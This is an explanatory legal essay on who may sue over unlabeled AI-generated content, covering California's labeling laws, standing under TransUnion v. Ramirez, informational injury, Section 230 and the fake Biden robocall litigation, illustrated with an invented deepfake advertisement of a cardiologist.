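# Who Is Harmed When AI Content Goes Unlabeled, and Who Can Sue

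## What an unlabeled fake is and what it takes to sue

AI labeling laws require certain companies and people to disclose that an image, video or recording came from artificial intelligence. California, New York and the European Union have all adopted such laws in recent years, largely because of deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio and video that resemble real people, things or events and would pass as authentic. Legislators have mostly left enforcement to public lawyers such as a state's attorney general. According to the law firm WilmerHale's review, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), only one of the AI and privacy bills that came out of California's 2026 session created a new right for private persons to sue, and it protects children who use companion chatbots. It is therefore often unclear who besides the state can sue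 over a missing label, and what harm they would have to show.

### One video and the people who might object to it

Take an invented case. A company that sells heart supplements pays a freelancer for an advertisement. The freelancer uses a commercial video generator to make a forty-second clip in which a real cardiologist, standing in a corridor of the hospital where she works, urges viewers to give up their blood-pressure tablets and order the company's capsules. The cardiologist has never heard of the capsules. No notice on the screen or in the sound discloses the AI. The company posts the clip on a social platform, where 300,000 people watch it. Several kinds of people might now have a complaint:

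- Recipients, meaning anyone who saw, heard or was sent the clip. Some believed it. Others noticed that the doctor's mouth moved oddly, and lost forty seconds.
- The depicted person, here the cardiologist, whose patients now think she sells capsules.
- A buyer who paid $79 for a bottle because a doctor had recommended it.
- A competitor, such as a rival supplement company that lost orders to the advertisement.
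- The hospital, which had to respond. Its staff spent two days answering phone calls and put out a denial.
- The public at large, including people who never saw the clip but will be a little slower to believe the next genuine video from a hospital.

These complaints are all plausible. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), a staff analysis of a labeling bill, describes a multinational company that lost $25.6 million in Hong Kong after an employee joined a video call on which every other participant, including the chief financial officer, was fake. *Is This Real?* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, lists fraud, consumer confusion and damage to reputation as risks to organizations when impostors imitate them or their staff.

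The supplement company, the freelancer, the firm that built the video generator, and the platform are all possible defendants. Which of them broke a labeling law depends on what kind of label the law requires and who must provide it.

### Labels that people see and marks that software reads

A visible label is a notice that a viewer can see or hear, such as a line of text across the cardiologist's clip or a spoken warning at the start. A machine-readable mark is hidden data or a watermark that software can detect but a viewer cannot. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026, called the visible kind a manifest disclosure and the hidden kind a latent disclosure. It originally defined "manifest" as easily perceived, understood or recognized by a natural person, and "latent" as present but not manifest.

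A machine-readable mark can be metadata attached to a file, such as the name of the generator and the time of creation, or a watermark inside the content itself, too faint for anyone to notice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that screenshots, file compression and ordinary image editors strip watermarks fairly easily. It also described how a person can make a genuine video look fake to software by feeding it into a generator that returns it unchanged except for an added watermark.

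The cardiologist's clip could therefore carry a working machine-readable mark and still look to all 300,000 viewers like footage of a doctor. A viewer learns of the mark only if the platform reads it and displays a notice, or if the viewer becomes suspicious and uploads the clip to a detection tool. Otherwise, the clip is unlabeled from the viewer's point of view.

Once people get used to visible labels, they may take any clip without one to be real. State Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the California act, gave this as one reason for amending it. In September 2026, the amending law, SB 1000, dropped the duty to offer a visible label but kept the machine-readable mark, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, objected that a visible label is still the easiest way for a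 consumer to find out where content came from, which could also be true. If Becker is right, an unlabeled fake does more harm as labels become more common, because viewers are more likely to believe it.

Labeling duties also differ in whom they bind. The main part of California's act binds the makers of AI systems. Under the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026), anyone who produces a generator that is publicly accessible in the state must put a machine-readable mark in the images, video and audio it produces, where technically feasible. Another California law, AB 2355, binds the people who put out campaign material, requiring clear disclosures on material that has been altered with AI.

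This difference matters in the cardiologist's case. If the generator put its mark in the file, its maker may have done everything the California act requires, and a viewer who wants to complain about the missing notice would have to pursue the supplement company or the freelancer under some other law that binds them. A duty on makers does have a clear advantage, because it can reach content from people who can't be expected to label it, such as the Hong Kong fraudsters.

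### Three hurdles in an American court

A plaintiff in the United States must show that some law allows them to sue, establish standing, and prove the claim on its merits. Courts treat these as separate requirements even where the facts overlap.

A private right of action lets private persons, not only public authorities, sue over a breach of a statute. A legislature can forbid something without creating one. For example, speeding is illegal, but a pedestrian who sees a car speed past cannot sue to collect the fine.

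The newest ruling on whether someone can sue under a federal statute that doesn't expressly allow it is the Supreme Court's *FS Credit Opportunities Corp. v. Saba Capital Master Fund, Ltd* (2026), which did not involve AI. Saba, an investor, sued to undo several investment funds' resolutions that it believed violated the Investment Company Act. The act did not expressly let Saba sue, and six justices refused to read that right into it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that the wording of such a statute must create rights for a particular class of persons. Wording that focuses on the regulated company is not enough, and a thorough scheme for agency enforcement counts against private suits.

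If Congress copied California's approach, it would order every "covered provider" to include a mark and leave the penalties to the attorney general. Under the reasoning in *FS Credit*, a recipient would be very unlikely to persuade a federal court that such a law implied a right to sue. State courts apply their own tests to state statutes, but *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) concludes that California's act creates no private right of action either.

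Older law offers other claims that don't depend on a labeling law. The buyer can sue for fraud. The cardiologist may be able to rely on the right of publicity, which *Is This Real?* describes as protecting a person against unauthorized commercial use of their name, likeness or voice.

When legislators create a private right of action, they sometimes include statutory damages, a sum set by statute and owed for each violation without proof of the size of the loss. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, for example, sets them between $100 and $1,000 for a willful violation. Such a sum could matter more to recipients of fakes than anything else in the statute, since it is hard to put a dollar value on forty wasted seconds. At $1,000 each, the 300,000 people who watched the cardiologist's clip would have claims worth $300 million. California's $5,000 per violation, by contrast, is a civil penalty. Public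 lawyers sue for it, and the act gives recipients no share.

To have standing, a plaintiff must have a personal injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In federal court the injury must also be concrete under *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court's leading modern case on standing. This means that it must be real, and a breach of a statute is not enough by itself. Physical harm and lost money easily qualify. Some intangible harms also qualify if they closely resemble harms that American courts have traditionally recognized, such as damage to reputation or the disclosure of private information. The plaintiff must show standing separately for each claim and each kind of relief, so a person may have standing to seek an injunction but not damages.

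Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion illustrates the rule with two imaginary plaintiffs. A factory in Maine breaks a federal environmental law and pollutes a neighbor's land. The neighbor sues, and so does a person in Hawaii whom the pollution never touched. Even if Congress gave both a right to sue for statutory damages, only the neighbor can go ahead in federal court, because the plaintiff in Hawaii would be suing only to make sure the factory obeys the law.

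The buyer who lost $79 and the cardiologist whose reputation suffered both resemble the neighbor in Maine. A recipient who saw through the clip is closer to the plaintiff in Hawaii, but he has one extra argument because the clip did reach him. If a law entitled him to a notice, he can claim an informational injury, the harm of being denied information he was legally owed. The public at large has the weakest position. The majority held that Congress cannot turn the general interest in having companies obey the law into a right for each citizen to sue, and that the executive branch decides which violations to pursue.

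Missing labels also raise a problem of causation. When a defendant's only violation is the missing label, the plaintiff must show that the lack of a label, and not just the fake, caused the injury. The buyer can testify that she would have kept her money if she had seen the words "AI-generated." The cardiologist has a harder case, because a label might have led fewer patients to believe the clip, but the clip would still have shown her making a sales pitch. A label would do almost nothing to reduce the harm to the target of a sexual deepfake, who has better reason to sue over the fake itself.

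### How a plaintiff can clear one hurdle and fall at another

Suppose Congress passed a law requiring visible labels on deepfake advertisements and letting every recipient sue for $1,000. A retired teacher who watched the cardiologist's clip and saw at once that it was fake would probably still lose in federal court, because he would have no concrete injury. He would probably lose even though the statute expressly let him sue and he could prove the violation with a screen recording.

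If the buyer's case instead falls under a law that only the attorney general can enforce, she has no right to sue under it, even though her $79 loss is a concrete injury that gives her standing. She can sue for fraud, but in most states she must prove that the company knew the clip was false or was reckless about it. Her claim fails on the merits because the company produces emails in which the freelancer assured it that the doctor had agreed to appear.

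The teacher may still be able to sue in state court. The requirement of a concrete injury comes from Article III of the US Constitution, which limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies" and does not bind state courts. Justice Clarence Thomas noted in his *TransUnion* dissent that Congress could still create rights for consumers, and that state courts might hear the cases of people whom the majority had shut out of federal court. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* (2021) reached the same conclusion about privacy statutes. Each state has its own rule on standing, and some require an injury much as the federal courts do. In a state that doesn't, the same plaintiff with the same clip could win in state court and lose in federal court.

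Article III does not apply to European courts, where national law determines who may sue. Germany, for example, allows some organizations to seek an injunction without proving that they were harmed themselves.

### Section 230 and the platform

Victims may want to sue the platform because it has money and a known address, while the person who made a fake may be anonymous or abroad. Section 230, which Congress enacted in 1996, usually prevents this. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, so a platform is generally not liable for what its users post. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights nonprofit, explains in *Section 230* (2023) that the provision prevents most civil suits over what other people say online, but that its protection has limits, such as not blocking federal criminal prosecutions.

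The rule covers users as well as services, so a viewer who merely reposts the cardiologist's clip will often have the same protection as the platform. The supplement company will not, because the advertisement is its own. The case is harder when the platform's own AI tool produces the fake at a user's request. Section 230 protects a service only for information that someone else supplied, and it is debatable whether the user or the platform supplied the fake.

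## TransUnion v. Ramirez: when being denied information counts as an injury

A viewer who finds a defendant that Section 230 does not protect still needs a concrete injury to sue in federal court. For someone whose complaint is a missing notice, the most important case is *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. The case, which did not involve AI, concerned a company that marked thousands of ordinary people as possible terrorists and then sent them confusing letters about it.

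### A car sale in Dublin, California

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, to buy a car. After he and his wife agreed on a price, the dealership ran a credit check through TransUnion, one of the three big American credit reporting agencies. His report included an alert that his name matched one on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. A salesman refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it in her own name.

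TransUnion had sold these alerts to businesses as an extra since 2002. Its software compared only first and last names, so it flagged many law-abiding people who shared a name with someone on the list. A jury had already punished the company for this in an earlier suit, in which a woman born in 1944 complained that TransUnion had matched her with a woman born in 1971. The jurors added a handwritten note to their verdict urging the company to overhaul its practices. TransUnion changed the wording to "potential match" but still did not compare birth dates.

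When Ramirez asked for his file, TransUnion mailed him a copy without the alert. The next day it sent a separate letter telling him he was a potential match, but left out the summary of consumer rights that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires with each disclosure. He sued on behalf of himself and everyone else who had received a similar letter in roughly the first seven months of 2011, 8,185 people in all. They claimed that TransUnion had not taken reasonable steps to keep their files accurate, had not given them their complete files, and had left the summary of rights out of the second letter. The jury agreed on every claim and awarded each person $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages. The total was more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million.

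Before the trial, both sides agreed that during those seven months TransUnion had sent potential creditors credit reports on only Ramirez and 1,852 others of the 8,185 people. That fact decided most of the case. The other 6,332 people had an alert in their files, but nobody proved that any business had seen it.

### Close enough to an old kind of harm

In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that the 1,853 could sue over the inaccurate files and the 6,332 could not. The test was whether each person's harm had a "close relationship" to a harm that American courts have traditionally accepted as grounds for a lawsuit. To apply it, a court identifies what happened to the plaintiff, finds the older legal claim it most resembles, and decides whether the resemblance is close enough, though it need not be exact.

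In *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016), Thomas Robins sued a website that compiled profiles of people, saying his profile had his age, job, education and family wrong. The Supreme Court held that he needed a concrete injury even though the Fair Credit Reporting Act let him sue, and it sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether he had one. The Court said some errors, such as a wrong zip code, were unlikely to harm anyone.

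The Court compared the injury of the 1,853 to an older claim, defamation. TransUnion objected that "potential match" was technically true, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the harm of being labeled a "potential terrorist" is close enough to the harm of being labeled a "terrorist." The comparison failed for the 6,332 because defamation requires that the false statement reach a third party. Kavanaugh likened their files to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer.

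The 6,332 also argued that TransUnion could have sent out their reports at any moment. Kavanaugh replied that a serious and imminent risk can justify an injunction, but that risk alone does not justify damages. Suppose a reckless driver swerves across the road behind a woman who gets home safely. She was at risk, but she cannot sue for damages because there was no crash. The plaintiffs had also not shown that the 6,332 knew about the alerts, so many of them might have first learned of the claimed injury when they were compensated for it. By the same reasoning, a fake video that never leaves the freelancer's laptop has not injured any viewer, however convincing it is.

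### The badly formatted letters

The claims about the letters are closer to a missing AI label than the claim about the files is. All 8,185 people said that TransUnion had not given them information the act entitled them to, in the form it required. Everyone except Ramirez lost these claims, and TransUnion had not seriously contested his standing to bring them. The majority found no evidence that any other class member had opened the letters, felt confused or distressed by them, or would have corrected a file if the letters had been right.

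The federal government, which took part without backing either side, argued that these people had an informational injury. Kavanaugh answered that they had received the information, only in the wrong format, and that the Fair Credit Reporting Act was not a public-disclosure law, meaning one that entitles every member of the public to certain information. He added that they had identified no "downstream consequences," such as losing the chance to fix an error before a lender saw it.

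Judges still disagree about how much of this binds them. If finding that the plaintiffs received the information in the wrong format was enough to decide the claim, a lower court can treat the remark about consequences as an aside. A viewer who received no label could then argue that the remark does not apply to her. A viewer who complains that a label was too small, or flashed by in half a second, has a weaker case, because he did receive the information, though in a poor format.

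Justice Clarence Thomas argued in his dissent that TransUnion had withheld information and that the majority was wrong to treat this as a formatting error. TransUnion had left the alert out of the copies of the files, and its separate letters had never mentioned that the alert was on anyone's credit report. The jury had found that the company willfully failed to disclose the information.

### Three older cases in which information was enough

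In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), Sylvia Coleman, a Black woman, asked a company near Richmond, Virginia, about apartments, and its employees told her none were available. They told Kent Willis, a white man, that some were. Both were testers, people who pose as customers to detect discrimination, and neither intended to rent. The Fair Housing Act forbids telling any person, because of race, that a home is unavailable when it is available. The Supreme Court held that Coleman could sue as a tester because she had been told the lie the act forbids, but that Willis could not because he had been told the truth.

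*Havens* is the most useful precedent for a recipient of a deepfake because it concerns false information rather than missing information. The cardiologist's clip also falsely conveys that a doctor recommended the capsules. But the company lied to Coleman because of her race, and discrimination is itself a harm, so a court that wants to limit *Havens* can say her injury was the discrimination rather than the false information.

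In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), two advocacy groups wanted records from an American Bar Association committee that advised the government on candidates for federal judgeships. They had standing because they had asked for the records and had not received them, even though any other citizen could have made the same complaint. They lost on the merits because the disclosure law did not cover the committee.

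In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), a group of voters wanted the commission to classify the American Israel Public Affairs Committee as a political committee, which would have forced the organization to publish information about its donors and spending. The Court accepted that lacking this information injured the voters, and it connected the injury directly to their voting.

Under a generous reading of these cases, a plaintiff needs only to have been denied information they had a legal right to. Under a strict reading, the plaintiffs in *Public Citizen* and *Akins* won because the missing information kept them from doing something, such as taking part in selecting judges or casting an informed vote.

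### How the appeals courts have divided

*Revisiting TransUnion's Underused Standing Rule, 5 Years On* (Caldwell and Batalden, 2026) reports that federal courts have cited *TransUnion* more than 5,000 times. Most appeals courts that have taken a position on informational injury apply the strict test. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, gave the most detailed version of that test in *The Public Interest Legal Foundation v. Secretary Commonwealth of Pennsylvania* (2025).

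In 2017 Pennsylvania disclosed that a software glitch at its driver's license offices had let ineligible people, including noncitizens, register to vote. The foundation, an out-of-state group that campaigns on election integrity, requested the records under the National Voter Registration Act, which requires states to make certain records public. The state refused. A trial court sided with the foundation on some of the records, but the appeals court ordered it to dismiss the case.

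Under the Third Circuit's test, a plaintiff must show that it did not receive information the law entitled it to, that this harmed it, and that the harm is connected to the interest Congress meant to protect. The foundation said that it could not study the voter rolls or publish educational material about them, and that it had spent time and money on the request. The court answered that the act's purpose is to get more people registered and voting, and that the foundation had no ties to Pennsylvania voters. The court left an exception for laws whose whole purpose is disclosure, such as the Freedom of Information Act, where not receiving the information is itself the harm.

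A plaintiff can pass the strict test without a dramatic injury. *Federal Court Standing in a Post-TransUnion World* (Simson and Mirdamadi, 2023) describes *Kelly v. RealPage*, in which renters said that a company had refused to disclose the sources behind inaccurate reports on them. The renters had standing because they could not get the errors corrected and landlords turned them down.

The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, disagrees. It held in *Laufer v. Naranda Hotels* (2023) that *TransUnion* does not extend to the kind of injury in *Public Citizen* and *Akins*. Deborah Laufer, a disabled woman from Florida, had sued hundreds of hotels because their reservation websites did not describe accessible rooms, as a federal rule requires. She was a tester who generally had no plans to stay at the hotels. The First and Fourth Circuits let her sue,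 while the Second, Fifth and Tenth did not. The First Circuit called the Supreme Court's remark about consequences an aside. As Simson and Mirdamadi recount, the Second Circuit had already required a plaintiff in a similar case to show some use for the information beyond the lawsuit.

The Supreme Court agreed to settle the matter in *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer*, but Laufer dropped her cases after a court disciplined one of her lawyers, and in December 2023 the justices held the case moot. They had another chance in the voter-records dispute. The Public Interest Legal Foundation's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025) makes the broad argument most plainly, that anyone who has asked for a public record and been refused has standing. The foundation had lost a similar case in Michigan, and its petition there, as listed in SCOTUSblog's *Public Interest Legal Foundation v. Benson*, also raised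 the question of whether *TransUnion* applies to a denial of public records.

The justices turned down both appeals without comment on March 2, 2026 (Stohr, 2026, *Supreme Court Rejects Group's Bid to See More State Voter Data*). The refusal leaves the lower rulings in place but does not endorse their reasoning. Four weeks later, Bloomberg Law's *Will Public Information Suits Clean Up Standing Mess?* (2026) described the law as being in "substantial confusion." The argument has since continued in a suit against the White House budget office, where the Campaign Legal Center (2026) warned in a brief that a narrower rule would reduce public accountability.

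Courts also disagree about how close a "close relationship" must be. Wilson (2026) describes a spectrum from judges who compare the modern claim with an old one element by element to judges who ask only whether the harm is of the same kind. The Fourth Circuit is also near the permissive end of this spectrum. In a case over a data breach at Elephant Insurance, according to Lawfare, Judge Julius Richardson rejected an element-by-element comparison and allowed the plaintiffs whose numbers had turned up on the dark web to sue. For a person who believed a fake video, the nearest old claim is fraud, which requires that the victim relied on the lie and lost something. A judge who compares element by element will want to see both.

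### Rulings in 2026

The 2026 decisions closest to AI labeling are about privacy. In *Thele v. Google*, two users complained that Google had turned on its Gemini AI features in Gmail, Chat and Meet without asking them. Judge Noel Wise, in San Jose, dismissed the case on July 7 because they had not shown that Gemini harmed them, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). The lawyer Vivian Wen explains in a blog post that the users listed sensitive information Gemini could have read, but none that it did read, and that they could not get an injunction because they could end the risk by switching the feature off. MLex's *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge* (2026) notes that the judge let them amend the complaint.

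*Thele* is a trial court ruling and binds no other judge, but its reasoning applies easily to unlabeled AI content. A plaintiff has to say what an unlabeled clip did to her, not just that it could have misled people. Another federal court in California used similar reasoning in April to dismiss a suit over a news website's trackers, which collected visitors' IP addresses, locations and browser types. Inside Class Actions' *Another Court Dismisses Website Privacy Suit for Lack of Article III Standing* (2026) describes that ruling as part of a growing series.

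The Supreme Court's recent standing decisions do not resolve any of this. In *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026), an emergency ruling of August 31, the justices let construction of a White House ballroom go ahead because the preservation group suing over it probably lacked standing. The group had relied on a single member, who expected to visit the neighborhood about once a month. Her complaint was about how the place would look, not about information. In *The Supreme Court's Ballroom Non-Decision*, Roberts (2026) thought the ruling left the doctrine murkier than before.

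### Three viewers of the same clip

The imaginary federal law requires visible labels on deepfake advertisements and lets each recipient sue for $1,000. Among the recipients of the cardiologist's clip, the retired teacher saw at once that it was fake. A bus driver believed it, thought about the capsules for a week and did nothing. The buyer believed it and spent $79.

On the strict reading, the teacher loses because the only effects he can point to are forty wasted seconds and some irritation. The Eleventh Circuit rejected a similar claim in *Trichell v. Midland Credit Management* (2020), a case that Kavanaugh relied on in *TransUnion*. Two people sued over debt-collection letters they called misleading, but neither had been misled, and the court noted that traditional misrepresentation claims required the victim to rely on the falsehood. On the generous reading, the teacher has a decent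 argument because he did not get a notice the law entitled him to. He resembles Coleman, who could sue even though she wasn't looking for an apartment. The company's best reply is that a label would have told him only what he already knew, whereas the voters in *Akins* lacked the information they wanted.

The bus driver's case is the hardest of the three. He believed something false because the label was missing, and a judge who asks only about the kind of harm might find this close enough to fraud. Most strict courts would probably still deny him standing, since he didn't act on the clip and lost nothing. In *Snyder v. LVNV Funding* (2023), a federal judge in New York denied standing to a debtor who said a confusing letter had kept her from borrowing money to accept a settlement. She had no evidence that her debt had grown in the meantime.

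The bus driver might argue that the deception upset him. Kavanaugh left open whether distress can be a concrete injury, but in another case that Simson and Mirdamadi describe, the Second Circuit refused to accept a bare statement that a lender's late paperwork had caused "great stress, mental anguish, and anxiety." The bus driver would need to give details, and preferably a reason why a supplement advertisement would distress him so much. Under the generous reading, he has standing without showing distress, and his claim to standing is stronger than the teacher's because he believed the false information.

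The buyer has standing under either reading. She lost money in the way a labeling law is supposed to prevent. The company can still contest causation, for instance by showing she had ordered the capsules before the clip appeared. A viewer who stopped taking his blood-pressure tablets and had a stroke would have an even clearer injury.

In a strict court, the teacher and the bus driver could also argue that a labeling law is purely about disclosure, like the Freedom of Information Act, and so falls within the Third Circuit's exception. It would help if Congress had passed the labeling rule as a separate act and written that every viewer has a right to know. The argument would still probably fail more often than not, because labels are meant to protect people from deception, and the Third Circuit considered the purpose of the whole voter registration act, not just its disclosure section.

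### Lost trust

Unlabeled fakes may also make everyone, including people who never saw the cardiologist's clip, a little slower to believe genuine videos. This could be the largest harm, but it is the least likely to give anyone standing to sue in federal court.

The justices said in *Akins* that a harm can be concrete even though many people share it, as when thousands of people suffer in the same mass accident. Lost trust is harder to sue over because it is also vague. A person who now doubts hospital videos usually can't name anything she would have done differently, or separate the effect of this clip from that of the thousands of other fakes she has seen or heard about. A damages award against one supplement company would not restore her confidence either. If she ignored a genuine warning from the hospital and became ill, she would have an injury of her own, though she would struggle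 to show that one missing label caused it.

Lost trust can count as an injury when it damages a particular person's reputation. In the Supreme Court's *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026), Congressman Michael Bost challenged an Illinois rule on counting mail-in ballots that arrive after election day. The majority gave him standing as a candidate, partly because counting unlawful votes erodes public confidence in the result and in the person elected. It described voters' interest in an accurate count as merely general. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented because she thought Bost's complaint was no different from the citizen and taxpayer suits that the Court has almost always rejected (Lee, *Court holds that all candidates can challenge rules governing vote*). Neither opinion offers much to an ordinary citizen. The cardiologist is better placed to sue, since her patients'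 loss of trust in her damages her own reputation.

### Why every class member needs an injury

Few people will hire a lawyer over a $1,000 claim, so suits over unlabeled content will often depend on class actions. Under *TransUnion*, every class member needs standing to recover individual damages, because a federal court has no power to order relief for an uninjured person, even in a class action. At the rate the appeals court had allowed, about $4,900 a person, limiting the award to the 1,853 class members with standing would reduce it from $40 million to about $9 million.

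The effect would be even larger for the cardiologist's clip. If 2,000 viewers bought capsules because of the clip and only they could recover $1,000 each, the supplement company would owe $2 million instead of $300 million.

The majority did not decide whether a court must weed out uninjured people before it certifies a class, that is, allows the case to proceed on everyone's behalf. The justices have since declined at least twice to take up the question, in a case against Nissan in October 2025 (Mealey's, *U.S. High Court Won't Decide Nissan's Question Regarding Class Members' Standing*, 2025) and in one against the drug company Takeda in March 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Painters and Allied Trades District Council 82 Health Care Fund v. Takeda*). TransUnion is back in the Third Circuit over another class of people who received letters. According to a brief supporting the company, described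 in Washington Legal Foundation's *Kaplan v. TransUnion* (2026), that class includes recipients with no proof of injury.

Standing can indirectly prevent certification even where plaintiffs don't have to prove it for every class member. In a class action for damages, the issues that members have in common must outweigh the individual ones. Mayer Brown (2026) reports on a suit accusing the advertising company Magnite of tracking people's browsing without consent. On July 20 a federal judge refused to certify any of the three proposed classes, partly because standing would have to be examined person by person. A class of everyone who saw the cardiologist's clip would face the same problem, since the company could insist on asking each viewer whether he believed it and what he did next. A class of buyers is easier to manage because the company's sales records show who paid.

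### The argument over the decision

Thomas's dissent, which the Court's three liberal justices joined, is still the main case against *TransUnion*. He argued that early American courts let people sue over violations of their own private rights without proving damage. A landowner could sue a trespasser who had harmed nothing, and the first Congress let copyright holders collect fixed sums even if they had lost no money. Courts required actual damage only when the defendant had broken a duty owed to the whole community. The Fair Credit Reporting Act's duties are owed to individual consumers, so in his view the jury's verdict should have been enough.

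Kavanaugh replied that this would let Congress get around Article III just by how it worded a law. For example, Congress could declare that every American has a personal right to clean air and may collect $100 from any business that breaks any pollution law anywhere. The Institute for Legal Reform (2022), which belongs to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, defends the ruling on similar grounds, arguing that courts required concrete harm when the Constitution was new and that the separation of powers requires it too. The Chamber's members are often the defendants in such suits, but the worry is fair. If each of 300,000 viewers could collect a $1,000 penalty, a single unlabeled advertisement could bankrupt a company even if hardly anyone believed it.

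Recent critics of the ruling focus on harms with no close historical precedent. Hua (2026) argues that privacy statutes often create new and ill-defined injuries, which makes them vulnerable under a test based on history. Wilson wants the Supreme Court to adopt a modified test that leaves Congress room to recognize modern harms. AI labeling is an extreme example, because courts in 1789 had heard nothing like a complaint about a synthetic video of a doctor. Defenders of the ruling can answer that fraud and defamation are old claims that already cover the buyer and the cardiologist.

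The dissenters would approach the three viewers differently. Thomas would ask whom the labeling duty protects. The imaginary law gives each recipient a right, so he would probably let the teacher sue, but he would see a law that merely ordered companies to mark their files as creating a duty to the public. Justice Elena Kagan agreed with the majority that a plaintiff needs a real harm, or a real risk of one, but thought that courts should defer to Congress if it could reasonably have expected the suit to compensate or prevent harm. Under her approach, all three viewers would probably have standing, because Congress could reasonably expect a $1,000 penalty per viewer to make advertisers use the label.

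## The fake Biden robocall: recipients who were not fooled

In January 2024, three New Hampshire voters answered calls in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden urged them to skip the state's primary. Like the hypothetical retired teacher who saw through the cardiologist's clip, they recognized the fake, and they voted anyway. In *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer*, a federal judge ruled that they had standing, and each won $7,500. The case is of limited help to other people who receive unlabeled fakes, because none of the injuries the judge accepted was the lack of an AI label.

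### Two days before the primary

Steve Kramer, a political consultant who sold automated calls to campaigns, asked an associate in November 2023 whether he could clone Biden's voice. On January 19 Kramer gave him a script. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2024) reproduces the message. The fake Biden complained that Republicans were trying to get Democrats to take part in their primary ("What a bunch of malarkey"), then asked listeners to "save your vote for the November election," although voting in a primary does not prevent anyone from voting in November. He added that voting on Tuesday would only help to elect Donald Trump again.

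Kramer wanted people to see a New Hampshire number on their phones so that they would pick up. He used Kathy Sullivan's number without permission. Sullivan was a former leader of the state Democratic Party, and her political group was asking Democrats to write in Biden's name. Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting Corporation to send the message to about 25,000 numbers on the evening of Sunday, January 21. The company suggested adding a line, in a different voice, telling people to call Sullivan's personal number if they wanted no more calls. An affiliate, Life Corporation, supplied the equipment, and Lingo Telecom put several thousand of the calls onto the public telephone network. By 7:12 that evening, 9,581 calls had gone out, according to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies. The message did not disclose that the voice was synthetic.

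Nancy Marashio, James Fieseher and Patricia Gingrich each received the call on their home landlines around dinner time. In March 2024 they sued, together with the League of Women Voters of the United States and its New Hampshire branch, which register and inform voters. Kramer never answered the complaint. Life and Voice Broadcasting both argued that people who spot a fake and vote anyway have not lost anything.

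### The injuries the judge accepted

Judge Steven McAuliffe of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire rejected that objection on March 26, 2025. In his *Order* (2025), he considered each claim separately and found an injury to the voters under each.

Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 forbids intimidating, threatening or coercing a person for voting, or attempting to do so. McAuliffe found that the message threatened people with a spoiled or diluted vote in November, and harm to Biden's campaign, if they voted in the primary. He drew on a New York case about robocalls that warned people off voting by mail, where the court held that a threat need not be violent. The companies argued that the call was at most misinformation and had misled none of the plaintiffs. McAuliffe answered that the three voters were still the targets of an unlawful attempt, even if a "clumsy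 and unsuccessful" one.

This is the boldest step in the ruling. A failed attempt looks much like the near miss with the reckless driver in *TransUnion*, a decision McAuliffe did not discuss. His best support is *Havens*, where Sylvia Coleman could sue simply because the company had told her a lie that the law forbids. One could argue that a voter who hears a threat that the law forbids can sue for the same reason. A stricter judge might still ask what there is to compensate when nobody was frightened.

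The second claim is stronger. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act forbids calls to a home line that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent, subject to some exemptions, and it lets recipients sue for $500 per violation. The injury is the intrusion. Courts have long heard suits over invasions of privacy and disturbances at home, and the *TransUnion* majority listed intrusion on a person's seclusion among the traditional harms. McAuliffe also cited a 2017 ruling that a technical violation of the act is a concrete injury. That ruling is hard to reconcile with *TransUnion*, but he didn't need it, since these calls had reached people at home in the evening.

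In February 2024, after investigating the New Hampshire calls, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the telephone act. The ruling matters most for AI systems that hold live conversations, because a caller might otherwise argue that their voices are neither recorded nor artificial. It made little difference to the fake Biden call, which was prerecorded and would have fallen under the act even if a human impressionist had made it. The ruling brings AI voices under the act's consent rule but does not require callers to label them, so a caller who has consent does not break that rule by failing to disclose the AI.

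The companies had a better argument on exemptions, because political calls to landlines do not need consent. McAuliffe left open whether the fake Biden call counted as political. But even exempt calls must offer an automated way to opt out, which records the person's number on a do-not-call list and ends the call. The fake Biden call instead told people to phone Kathy Sullivan, which plainly did not comply.

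The other two claims rested on New Hampshire election statutes. RSA 664:14-a requires a prerecorded political message to identify, within its first 30 seconds, the candidate or organization behind it and whoever paid for it. RSA 664:14-b forbids misrepresenting the origin of a campaign call, for example with a false caller ID. Both let "any person injured" by a violation sue. McAuliffe accepted the voters' account that the call had intruded on their private time, that the false number had kept them from finding out who was responsible, and that they had no workable way to stop further calls. He cited a legislator who sponsored RSA 664:14-a in 2003 and testified that such calls interfere with privacy and the quiet enjoyment of one's home.

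### What an AI label would have changed

Even if Kramer had opened the recording with the words "This voice was generated by AI," the calls would still have come at dinner time, with a false caller ID, an opt-out that led to Sullivan, and no named sponsor. The telephone claim and both state claims would have been almost as strong. Only the Voting Rights Act claim might have been weaker, since a warning about losing one's vote is less alarming from an anonymous machine than from the president.

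All four claims would have survived even if Kramer had hired a skilled human mimic instead of using AI. This may be why the free-speech objections that laws aimed specifically at election deepfakes face played no part in the ruling.

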